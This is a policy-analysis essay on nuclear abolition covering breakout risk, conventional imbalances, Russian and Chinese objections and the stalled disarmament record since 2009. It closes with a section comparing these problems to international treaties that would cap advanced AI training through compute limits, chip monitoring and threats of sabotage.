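| Zero, but both sides rebuild small arsenals during the war | 4% | 20 million | 800,000 |

In the first two rows, zero is four times as likely to fail as small arsenals but leads to fewer deaths on average. It would remain the better choice until its crises turned nuclear ten times as often as those under small arsenals. In the third row, the war lasts long enough for both sides to rebuild, and zero becomes much worse than small arsenals. Glaser made a similar point when he wrote that disarmament makes nuclear war slower to begin but does not rule it out.

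The table leaves out nuclear wars that start by accident and conventional wars that, as realists claim, nuclear weapons might have prevented. Zero has a clear advantage on accidents, because a false alarm cannot lead to a nuclear launch if there are no weapons. Small arsenals on submarines come fairly close, since a government that is sure its weapons would survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A small arsenal in a few known bunkers would carry the greatest risk of accidental war, because its owner might feel it had to fire before losing its weapons.

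The comparison depends most on whether the first country to rearm could stop its rivals from following. If it could, even a short monopoly might become permanent, and rearming would be the best choice whatever the others did. Schelling would then be right to prefer a world with some nuclear weapons. If it could not, a head start would be worth little, and quick detection would remove most of the temptation to use it. The lower death toll would then favour zero. Schelling's view is stronger with current technology, because weapons plants are much easier to find and destroy than a missile submarine on patrol. That would change if submarines became easier to track, or if governments learned to hide and duplicate their means of rebuilding.

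## Conventional military superiority and the objections of Russia and China

After abolition, countries could no longer use nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks. This would worry the United States least, because it has had the strongest conventional forces for decades. The Hudson Institute recalls that in 1994 Paul Nitze, an architect of American nuclear strategy, wanted the United States to rely more on precise conventional weapons than on nuclear ones for deterrence. Perkovich and Acton quote Harold Brown's warning that other countries value nuclear weapons as equalisers because they fear American forces might attack them or overthrow their governments.

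During the Cold War, NATO doubted that it could stop the larger Soviet forces in Europe by conventional means, so it relied on nuclear weapons to offset them. It refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and at the peak the United States kept about 7,000 on the continent. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, but Russia dropped that promise in 1993, when its army was shrinking and NATO had become the stronger side.

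Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons in the same way against India, which spent almost nine times as much on defence in 2024. Perkovich and Acton expected Pakistan to demand limits on India's conventional forces before it cut its own arsenal. India would answer that it also needs those forces against China, which builds its own mainly with the United States in mind. Israel, by contrast, already has the strongest armed forces in its region. But because it is so small, it fears losing even one war, and it would care as much about its neighbours' intentions as about their present strength.

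### Russia's fear of precision weapons

Russia revised its official nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It now reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version referred to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state. Russian officials also want disarmament talks to take account of non-nuclear weapons. These include precise long-range conventional weapons and any weapons the United States might put in space, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal.

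Independent Russian analysts share some of these concerns. Alexei Arbatov, a former member of Russia's parliament who supports arms control, judged in *Gambit or Endgame?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2011) that both countries' doctrines made radical disarmament unlikely. He also linked Russia's short-range nuclear weapons to America's long-range precision weapons. According to another Carnegie Endowment paper, Russia cannot afford to match the conventional arsenals of either NATO or China. Abolition would therefore leave it with conventionally stronger neighbours on both sides.

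Gormley (2009), in *The Path to Deep Nuclear Reductions*, examined how realistic the Russian fears were. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who took part in most of the Soviet Union's strategic arms talks with the United States, worried that conventional weapons could hit Russia's missile silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines in port. One Russian report claimed that by 2012–2015 such an attack could destroy 70 to 80 per cent of the country's nuclear forces, and that American missile defences could stop the rest.

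Gormley, an American missile specialist, considered this fanciful. The 450-kilogram warhead of a Tomahawk cruise missile would do little damage to a hardened silo. Even a conventional warhead on a Trident ballistic missile would have to land within about five inches of the centre of the silo's cover. Russia could hide its 180 or so mobile missiles once they had left their bases, and any that survived could devastate the United States.

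The war in Ukraine has shown that some of Dvorkin's targets are vulnerable. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that warns Russia of missile attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and destroyed bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. Silos and submarines at sea remain much harder to hit, so Gormley's conclusion still holds for most of Russia's arsenal. But his strongest reassurance, that Russia could retaliate with its surviving missiles, would no longer apply after abolition. The targets would then include the laboratories and factories Russia needed to rebuild its weapons, and these are much easier to destroy than silos. American precision weapons would therefore threaten Russia more then than they do now.

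The war has also widened the gap between Russia and NATO. Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022 and has spent years fighting a much smaller country that NATO's members supply. Finland and Sweden have joined the alliance, and its European members have promised to spend much more on defense. Better conventional weapons have not made Russia less reliant on nuclear ones. Gormley notes that in 2000 the Russian government called this reliance temporary and expected new cruise missiles and other precision weapons to reduce it by 2020. Russia now fires such missiles at Ukraine regularly, but its 2024 doctrine gives nuclear weapons a larger role.

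### What China objects to

Pan Zhenqiang denied that China needs nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, he called it a "gross mistake" to suggest that China might use them to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan. China has promised since its first test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Zhao (2018), a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *A Response to Lewis A. Dunn's Proposal* that China's conventional forces were weak at the time and that a threat of first use would have been valuable. Zhao thinks China's leaders gave up this advantage partly for moral reasons.

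However, Zhao also reports that China and Russia worry about being at a disadvantage in a world without nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Pan's claim. An arsenal that China keeps only for retaliation can still make an American president more cautious about starting a conventional war, because neither side can be sure the war would stay conventional. China would lose that benefit after abolition even if it had always meant to keep its promise.

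China's official conditions concern several kinds of American forces. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office asked the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, and said that disarmament must not make any country less secure. It also complained about missile defences and the intermediate-range missiles that "a certain country" had deployed in Asia. Disarmament ambassador Li Song was more direct, saying that the United States should give up its global missile defence system, keep intermediate-range missiles out of Asia and Europe, and stop protecting its allies with nuclear weapons, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

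Missile defence is especially sensitive for China because its arsenal is still much smaller than America's. Zhao cites the dispute over a single American missile-defence battery in South Korea, of a type not classed as a defence against intercontinental missiles. He expects much worse disputes over systems that are.

Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, argued in *Zero* (Li 2014) that these technologies are a problem for small arsenals but not for abolition. Like George Lewis, he expected better interceptors to tempt countries with small arsenals to build more warheads, and he thought a rival's precision weapons and intelligence would do the same. If countries had no warheads, he argued, interceptors would help deter cheating, as Schell also thought, and good intelligence would help expose it. He concluded that new technology would probably support abolition.

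Li is probably right about interceptors and intelligence. But Perkovich and Acton expected Russia and China to refuse to cut their arsenals to low levels while American defences kept improving, and states cannot reach zero without first making those cuts. Li's argument is weaker for conventional strike, which he considered only as a threat to nuclear weapons. After abolition, conventional missiles could still destroy airfields, ports and government buildings, and the attacker would no longer fear nuclear retaliation.

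### The enforcer's dilemma

A strong conventional power could also help to protect a nuclear ban. Perkovich and Acton thought that the United States might deter or defeat a small breakout without nuclear weapons of its own. But the conventional forces it would need also make other countries reluctant to disarm. If it gave up its most powerful strike weapons to persuade Russia and China to disarm, it would be less able to stop a violator.

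Suppose, with invented figures, that Varland could build a bomb at any of four plants, and that destroying each plant would take 50 conventional missiles. The enforcers would need 200 missiles within range. But those missiles could also destroy Varland's air bases and ministries even if it had broken no rules, so Varland might refuse to disarm while they were there. A treaty that allowed the enforcers only 100 missiles would reduce that threat, but they could then destroy only two of the four plants if Varland did break the rules.

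Governments could try to divide the missiles among rivals. If three major powers had 70 each, none could destroy all four plants alone, but the three together could. This would protect Varland from a power acting alone, but any of the three could also prevent the destruction of all four plants by refusing to take part. The arrangement would therefore require agreement among the great powers, which the Security Council has often failed to reach.

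### Limits on missiles and interceptors

Arms control treaties have usually worked by counting weapons. Perkovich and Acton thought limits on American conventional power would be much harder to negotiate, because the American advantage comes from accuracy, satellites and fast communications as well as numbers. Gormley's proposed limits on how the United States deploys and counts particular weapons would avoid some of this difficulty.

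One possible limit would keep four American submarines, which can each carry 154 Tomahawks, at least 200 nautical miles from any coast. Gormley calculated that their missiles, with a range of 2,500 kilometres, could then reach only nine of the 14 areas where Russia keeps its strategic nuclear forces. The other five areas contained 57 per cent of its land-based strategic missile force. The limit would substantially reduce the threat, but Russia could not easily check compliance, because submarines depend on keeping their location secret. American aircraft and surface ships would also remain free to come closer.

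He also suggested counting long-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads as if they were nuclear, because a country under attack could not tell the difference in time. New START did this until it expired, but it did not cover Tomahawks launched from submarines. Gormley thought Washington would also resist counting those as nuclear weapons.

In 2009 the Obama administration planned to field only 30 of the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States from long-range missiles, down from the 44 planned earlier. Brad Roberts, who led the Pentagon's review, said that the country would not build enough to threaten the major powers. Dvorkin estimated that until about 2015 it could take as many as ten of these interceptors to stop one Russian warhead, so 30 might have stopped only three.

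The United States later built the other 14 anyway. At Dvorkin's rate, 44 interceptors could stop only four warheads, a trivial share of today's Russian arsenal. But if Russia had cut its arsenal to 100 warheads and a surprise attack had destroyed 90 of them, the same interceptors could stop four of the remaining ten, and 100 interceptors could stop all ten. Gormley therefore wanted the United States to consider a binding limit on interceptors, and thought putting them in space would be foolhardy.

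American policy has since moved the other way. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. It is meant to stop attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller powers. The plan includes interceptors in space, which may never work well enough to stop a large attack, but Zhao observed that even technologies that do not yet exist can frighten a distrustful rival. In its 2025 white paper, China lists the ability to penetrate missile defences among the nuclear capabilities it is improving.

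### Regional limits, promises and a slower last stage

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and also capped their artillery, other armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. Its members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons. Arbatov thought any deal on short-range nuclear weapons would require reviving the treaty, but Russia formally left in 2023.

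Perkovich and Acton wanted similar arrangements near Russia and China and in South Asia. These could make a surprise invasion harder, which would help Russia's smaller neighbours and Pakistan. They would do less about missiles and bombers that can strike from thousands of kilometres away. A new treaty would also have to cover the cheap drones that both armies in Ukraine now use in huge numbers and that factories could replace quickly.

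The United States could also promise not to change governments by force. Perkovich and Acton proposed a partial version of this promise, under which it would not intervene alone or in small coalitions, though they still wanted to allow force against the worst violations of international law. Russia and China have reason to doubt even this limited promise. In 2011 they let the Security Council authorise force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. Russia would have to make the same promise, and its neighbours would be just as sceptical after its attempt to seize Kyiv.

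A slower final stage would require less of every state at the start. Perkovich and Acton argued that conventional imbalances need not stop the United States and Russia from cutting to low numbers, because even a small nuclear force that survived an attack could threaten an enemy's capital. Arbatov (2019), in *A New Era of Arms Control*, argued that only continued nuclear arms control could create the conditions for limiting new kinds of weapons. These are good reasons not to wait for conventional parity before making the first cuts. But a slower final stage would also leave states with small arsenals for longer, and Li expected interceptors and precision weapons to destabilize small arsenals most. Reppy and Kelleher also expected conventional superiority to matter more as nuclear arsenals shrank.

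Zhao thought that people were becoming less willing to accept heavy losses, and he hoped that the prospect of a conventional war might eventually deter governments as well as a nuclear threat does. Russia has suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties in Ukraine and kept fighting, which suggests that attitudes have not changed enough in at least one major power.

### If China becomes the stronger side

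China has much less reason to fear American conventional power than it did in 2009. It now has more warships than the United States and a large force of conventional missiles that can reach American bases in the western Pacific. The United States still spends far more on its armed forces, but it would have to move much of its force across the Pacific to fight a war over Taiwan. China might soon be better off in a war near its own coast if neither side had nuclear weapons.

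So far this has not made China more willing to disarm, and its nuclear arsenal has grown along with its conventional forces. One explanation is that local superiority does not protect China's missiles and leaders from long-range American weapons. Zhao offers others that have little to do with the conventional balance: nuclear weapons bring prestige, and the organisations that build them want to keep doing so. If he is right, even full conventional parity would remove only one of China's reasons for keeping its nuclear weapons.

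China's military growth gives the United States and its allies a stronger reason to keep their nuclear weapons. In 2023, a congressional commission warned that if American and allied conventional forces fell short, the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons, as NATO did against the Soviet Union. If nuclear weapons were abolished, Japan would lose American nuclear protection and be the first country affected.

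Perkovich and Acton thought the United States and Japan could replace that protection with more conventional weapons or with agreed limits on both sides. Japan has already begun buying Tomahawks. But a build-up large enough to reassure Japan could revive China's fear of a conventional attack, and China could respond by expanding its own forces. Agreed limits would avoid this race, but they would have to leave Japan able to defend itself without leaving American forces able to cripple China.

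## Why progress stopped after Obama's 2009 Prague speech

Abolition may have made so little progress after 2009 partly because Russia and China feared American conventional weapons. Analysts and campaigners also blame bargains in the US Senate, crises over new nuclear programmes, the fates of Libya and Ukraine, weak public pressure, and a goal too distant to guide policy. The dates help to separate these explanations, because Washington and Moscow agreed to limits in 2010 but not to further cuts in 2013.

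### From Prague to the end of New START

On 5 April 2009 Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He cautioned in *Remarks of President Barack Obama (Excerpts)* (2009) that this might not happen in his lifetime, and said that America would keep an effective arsenal as long as nuclear weapons existed. He also promised a new treaty with Russia and an effort to ratify the test ban. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Obama outlines goal of nuke free world*, a North Korean rocket launch the same day upstaged the speech.

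Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START a year later. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, but did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons. Russia gave up little, since it was already below the warhead limit when the treaty took effect in February 2011. By the treaty's count, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads then and the United States had 1,800.

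New START needed 67 votes in the Senate and got 71. To win those votes, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and over $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who bargained hardest for this spending, voted against the treaty anyway. By 2017 the Congressional Budget Office expected the arsenal to cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years.

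In Berlin in June 2013, Obama proposed that the United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads by up to another third, to about 1,000 each. Russia declined, citing American missile defences and precision weapons, and wanted other nuclear powers to join any further cuts. Russia annexed Crimea the following March. In 2016 Obama considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but his secretaries of state, defense and energy opposed the idea, Asian allies were uneasy, and he dropped it.

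The existing limits then began to disappear. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres since the 1980s. The US government said that Russia had deployed a banned missile and objected that the treaty did not bind China. In 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year later and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023.

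In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after it expired, but did not offer to let inspectors return. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* said there was no reason why both countries could not respect the limits for that year. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

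### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties last agreed on a final document in 2010. They have since failed three times in a row, which Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes had never happened before. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the latest failure mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because he saw there was no consensus.

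An agreement on Iran would have achieved little disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons from the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight, and the final version asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' resistance. The resistance is more revealing, because governments that were accusing one another of nuclear build-ups and secret tests still cooperated to avoid promising cuts.

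Other countries' one success was keeping support for the test ban in the draft. The United States tried to remove it, but most of the conference wanted it to stay. The next review conference is due in 2031.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states is now moving towards zero. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, for a total of about 620, and now has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. India probably added a few warheads in 2025, Pakistan is accumulating bomb material, and Israel is believed to be modernising its arsenal. The American and Russian stockpiles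 were fairly stable, but SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads. It also expects new weapons to outnumber dismantled ones soon, which would end the long fall in the world total.

### Bargains in Washington

The Senate was probably not the main obstacle, since Obama also made little progress where he did not need its votes. Russia turned down his 2013 proposal before the Senate had anything to vote on, and he never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which he could have done without a vote. A president could also withdraw weapons without waiting for a treaty, as George H. W. Bush did with thousands of short-range weapons in 1991.

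American domestic politics helps explain why the United States has not ratified the test ban. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and Obama never asked for another vote. The bargain over New START also tied a modest treaty to a large building programme, although much of that spending would have come anyway because the submarines and missiles were ageing. Such programmes are hard to stop once they begin. Sentinel, the new American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost estimate, and Kristensen and Korda note that officials had dismissed apparently workable alternatives that might have cost far less. American domestic politics does not explain why China, India or North Korea built more weapons.

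### Russian and Chinese fears

Russia accepted limits that required it to give up little and refused cuts that might have left it exposed, as we would expect if it feared American power. Between New START and the Berlin proposal, NATO helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, and Putin, who was more suspicious of Washington than Medvedev, returned to the presidency. Fear of the United States therefore explains the change in Russia's position between 2010 and 2013 better than public indifference or how distant abolition seemed, neither of which changed much in those years.

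American concessions are a less clear test. In March 2013 Obama cancelled the part of a planned European missile shield that Russia said threatened its long-range missiles, but Moscow still rejected his proposal three months later. However, he had announced 14 more interceptors in Alaska at the same time as the cancellation, so Russian officials could say the threat had merely moved. They could also exaggerate their fears to justify forces they wanted for other reasons.

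Kristensen and Korda think China is probably trying to strengthen its ability to retaliate by putting some warheads on missiles in peacetime and adding a new early-warning system. A country might do this because it fears a first strike, or because it wants more freedom to act in Asia. At the 2026 conference, China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, rejected an American proposal for multilateral talks and accused the United States of using it to shift its own responsibilities onto others.

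### New nuclear programmes

Proliferation crises cannot explain much of the halt in cuts to the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. North Korea tested its second bomb seven weeks after the Prague speech, but the two countries still signed New START the next year. The 2015 deal eased the crisis over Iran by sharply limiting its nuclear programme, but no new American or Russian reductions followed.

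North Korea and Iran had more influence on allies and on the NPT. North Korea tested two bombs in 2016, which gave Japan and South Korea more reason to oppose a U.S. promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The dispute over Iran prevented agreement at the 2026 NPT review conference.

### The fates of Libya and Ukraine

In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the agreement under which Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme had been a trick to prepare for an attack. In 2018 John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, which then threatened to cancel its summit with Trump. Many people similarly concluded from the invasion of Ukraine that a government that gives up nuclear weapons may regret it.

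The Libyan and Ukrainian examples are weaker than they first appear. Libya had no bomb to give up, and many of its centrifuge parts were still in crates. Ukraine could not launch the warheads on its territory. North Korea had tested two bombs before NATO intervened in Libya, so the intervention could at most have reinforced its earlier decision to build nuclear weapons. South Africa, which did dismantle a nuclear arsenal, has not been invaded.

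Governments may still act on the simpler lesson, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have given them another reason to. If they do, we should expect more countries to try to build the bomb. No new country has built one since North Korea, but the *Nuclear Complacency Report 2025* (Carnegie Council and Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2025) lists South Korea, Japan and Poland among those openly considering nuclear options. These cases probably make it harder to persuade small or threatened countries to disarm. But Russia's refusal in 2013 came before it annexed Crimea, so what happened to Ukraine cannot explain that refusal.

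### Weak public pressure

In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the nuclear arms race, and five years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. No protest on that scale followed the Prague speech. The Carnegie Council and its partner describe fading memories of Hiroshima and the Cold War and "passive acceptance of a new arms race".

However, the largest cuts came in the 1990s, after the marches had ended, and New START passed without a comparable movement. Mass protest may help a government that is already willing to negotiate, but deep cuts do not seem to require it. A protest movement would also have little chance of changing policy in Russia or China, where the authorities suppress independent protest.

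The campaigner Timmon Wallis would put pressure on arms companies instead. According to Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear Abolition. A Scenario* (2026), he considers them the central obstacle and wants the countries that have signed the TPNW to push them into supporting abolition. This might influence some Western companies, because they have foreign customers and investors to lose. Russian and Chinese weapons makers are largely state-owned and would have much less reason to care.

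### A goal too far away

Governments can easily endorse a goal that they do not expect to reach while in office. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that governments strongly supported the treaty in speeches at the review conference but had done little to follow through. Obama's record suggests that endorsing abolition did not speed up disarmament. The American stockpile fell by about half under George W. Bush, who never adopted the goal, and by about a fifth under Obama. Bush had more surplus warheads to remove, so the comparison does not show that endorsing the goal slowed disarmament.

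Governments knew what the next steps toward abolition were and chose not to take them, so the distance of the goal was probably not the main problem. The test ban was ready to ratify and Obama's 2013 proposal could have taken effect within years, but both failed. In October 2025, Trump even announced that he had ordered new nuclear tests, according to IPS's *Nuclear Disarmament Conversations Cannot Lose Traction*.

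### Perkovich's change of emphasis

Fear between rivals explains more of this record than the other causes do, but domestic politics is also part of the explanation. George Perkovich has moved towards a similar view. In 2008, when abolition was gaining political support, he and James Acton published a paper that concentrated on how states could verify and enforce it. Lawrence Freedman wrote in the Carnegie Endowment debate that they had helped to turn abolition from a dream into a practical possibility.

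By contrast, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, argue that preventing nuclear war now depends more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons. Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida work on disarmament at Nagasaki University. The three want disarmament to follow political settlement and "stabilized competition", in which the major powers remain rivals but their rivalry is less likely to lead to war. Arms Control Today's *September 2025 Books of Note* (2025) reports that they expect to frustrate both supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence.

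In 2009 Perkovich and Acton had already quoted Harald Müller's warning that preventing a return to great-power rivalry was urgent. But they treated better relations as something governments could pursue while working out how to verify and enforce zero, whereas the 2025 book puts better relations first.

The history of arms control partly supports this order. The American stockpile fell by more than half between 1987 and 1994, as the Cold War ended. But Washington and Moscow first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War, and they extended New START in 2021 despite Russia's annexation of Crimea. The INF Treaty also came before the end of the Cold War and may have helped bring it about. Rivals can therefore agree on limits without a political settlement, and sometimes improve their relations by doing so, but they have made their deepest cuts only when the rivalry was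 fading. William Potter, who directs a non-proliferation institute in California, told IPS that the nuclear-armed states now do not trust one another at all.

### How abolitionists reply

Many abolitionists deny that a lack of quick results proves them wrong. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, the TPNW's negotiators saw stigmatizing nuclear weapons as part of a long-term plan and never expected the treaty to eliminate them soon. This is a fair answer to critics who expected immediate disarmament, but it makes the strategy hard to test, because supporters can always say that stigma needs more time to work.

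Some of their allies are less patient. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff told members of the treaty that it had not put enough pressure on the nuclear-armed states. She asked the members to press for a freeze on the major nuclear forces and for new talks between Washington and Moscow. Both steps would fit Perkovich's stabilized competition, so the two camps may agree more about what to do next than about how abolition will eventually come about.

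Abolitionists have a stronger reply to the demand that political settlement come first. They argue that this demand lets the nuclear-armed states postpone disarmament because of bad relations those states caused, while everyone else lives with the danger. The Loop's *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons* quotes the TPNW members' conclusion that deterrence is "not a sustainable approach to security" because it relies on creating extreme risks. Unlike realists, many abolitionists see the war in Ukraine as a reason to get rid of nuclear weapons, because they think Russia's arsenal helped to shield its invasion by keeping NATO out. However, this argument leaves open how Ukraine and its neighbours can protect themselves while Russia keeps its arsenal.

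### What nobody has tried

The years since 2009 provide evidence about whether governments would move toward abolition, but much less about whether abolition would last. Russia and the United States each still have more than 3,000 usable warheads, and no group of states has enforced a ban on nuclear weapons that applied to all of its own members. The Security Council's failures over Iran and North Korea are discouraging, but its permanent members were trying to enforce rules on others that they did not accept for themselves. They might cooperate better if they had all disarmed, as Jonathan Schell believed, or they might be too frightened to confront a violator, as Brad Roberts feared.

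The same is true of a broader objection from Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025. In a review of Perkovich and Acton's 2008 paper, which the Carnegie Endowment summarises, he argued that abolition would seem to require a world government. Müller's concert of powers was meant to avoid the need for one, but no such concert has ever had to police a nuclear ban.

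## What the nuclear debate does and does not tell us about deep limits on AI

Deep AI restraint is an agreement between rival powers to stop or tightly cap the development of the most capable AI systems. No governments have signed one. The researchers who have drafted or modelled such agreements borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, and like the planners of nuclear abolition, they must work out what would stop a party from secretly starting again.

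Developers create an AI system by training it on specialised chips, which carry out an enormous number of calculations. These calculations gradually adjust the billions of numerical settings, called weights, that determine how the system behaves. The finished weights are a computer file, and the same kinds of chips can then run the system for users.

### A draft treaty and a threat of sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of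 what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods, and the halt could last for decades.

The draft's preamble and first article follow the NPT and, like the NPT, it relies on inspectors and export controls. But it is meant to be stricter. The NPT has remained in force even though four states got the bomb outside it, whereas Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. Members would therefore have to help prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, or at least not obstruct others trying to prevent it.

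*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by a safety researcher and two technology executives, proposes relying on threats more than on a treaty. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project. They could begin with spying, go on to secret sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable, and the paper similarly proposes that states agree not to bury data centres out of reach. It also proposes building them far from cities, as governments did with missile silos.

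The comparison with mutual assured destruction is loose, because that doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack, while this one threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants is a closer precedent. The enriched uranium may have survived those strikes, and copies of a model's weights could likewise survive the destruction of a data centre.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of standoff is stable only if each side can see and disable the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may learn to protect their projects from spies and hackers. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and a government might have to choose between tolerating a rival's project and starting a war.

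### Counting chips

Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. Training a leading system takes thousands of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium.

However, a chip is more like a centrifuge, because training doesn't use it up and the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Large data centres that serve hospitals and banks would give Varland a latent capacity for AI breakout, just as its fuel plant gives it one for nuclear weapons.

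The draft treaty's definitions allow a rough calculation of how fast Varland could use that capacity. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion calculations a second. The table's figures are based on the assumption that Varland gets half of that in practice.

| Chips | Run of 10²⁴ calculations | Run of 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored group) | 4 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
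| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months |
| 1 million | 34 minutes | 2 days | 23 days |

The 16-chip limit would therefore work well against small secret clusters, unless someone managed to link many of them. It would do nothing about a government that expelled the inspectors and took over its own data centres. The treaty could ban all large data centres, but countries would then lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both and rely on monitoring and enforcement.

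It is also unclear which column of the table matters. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues set their limit low for this reason.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. The draft proposes combining sales records, power use, intelligence and informants. Records of chips should be better than records of plutonium made in the 1950s, because the industry is young and has few suppliers. But as with plutonium, a small percentage error could leave a large quantity unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total.

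### Weights survive and methods improve

Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a warhead, but if they watch it delete a file of model weights, they can't confirm that no copy remains. Many developers have also published their weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared these open models with the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep private. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on tests with unpublished questions (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

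Hidden copies would ruin a treaty that required states to delete their present systems. They matter less for a treaty that stops states from building better systems, since a hidden copy of a system everyone has gives nobody an advantage. The equivalent of a hidden warhead would be a stronger model that a developer trained in secret before the treaty took effect. Raschka notes that companies may have earlier reached the scores he compares, using private models.

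A bigger difference from the nuclear case is that AI methods keep improving. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and Varland could train it without asking anyone's permission. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but eventually they would cover ordinary home computers. A single discovery could also bring about two years of normal progress at once, as did the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

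The draft treaty bans research for this reason. Nuclear treaties offer little help with such a ban, because they limit tests, materials and weapons much more than ideas. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage informants. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Finding a new method in use would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, but these checks would miss a discovery that a team had not yet used.

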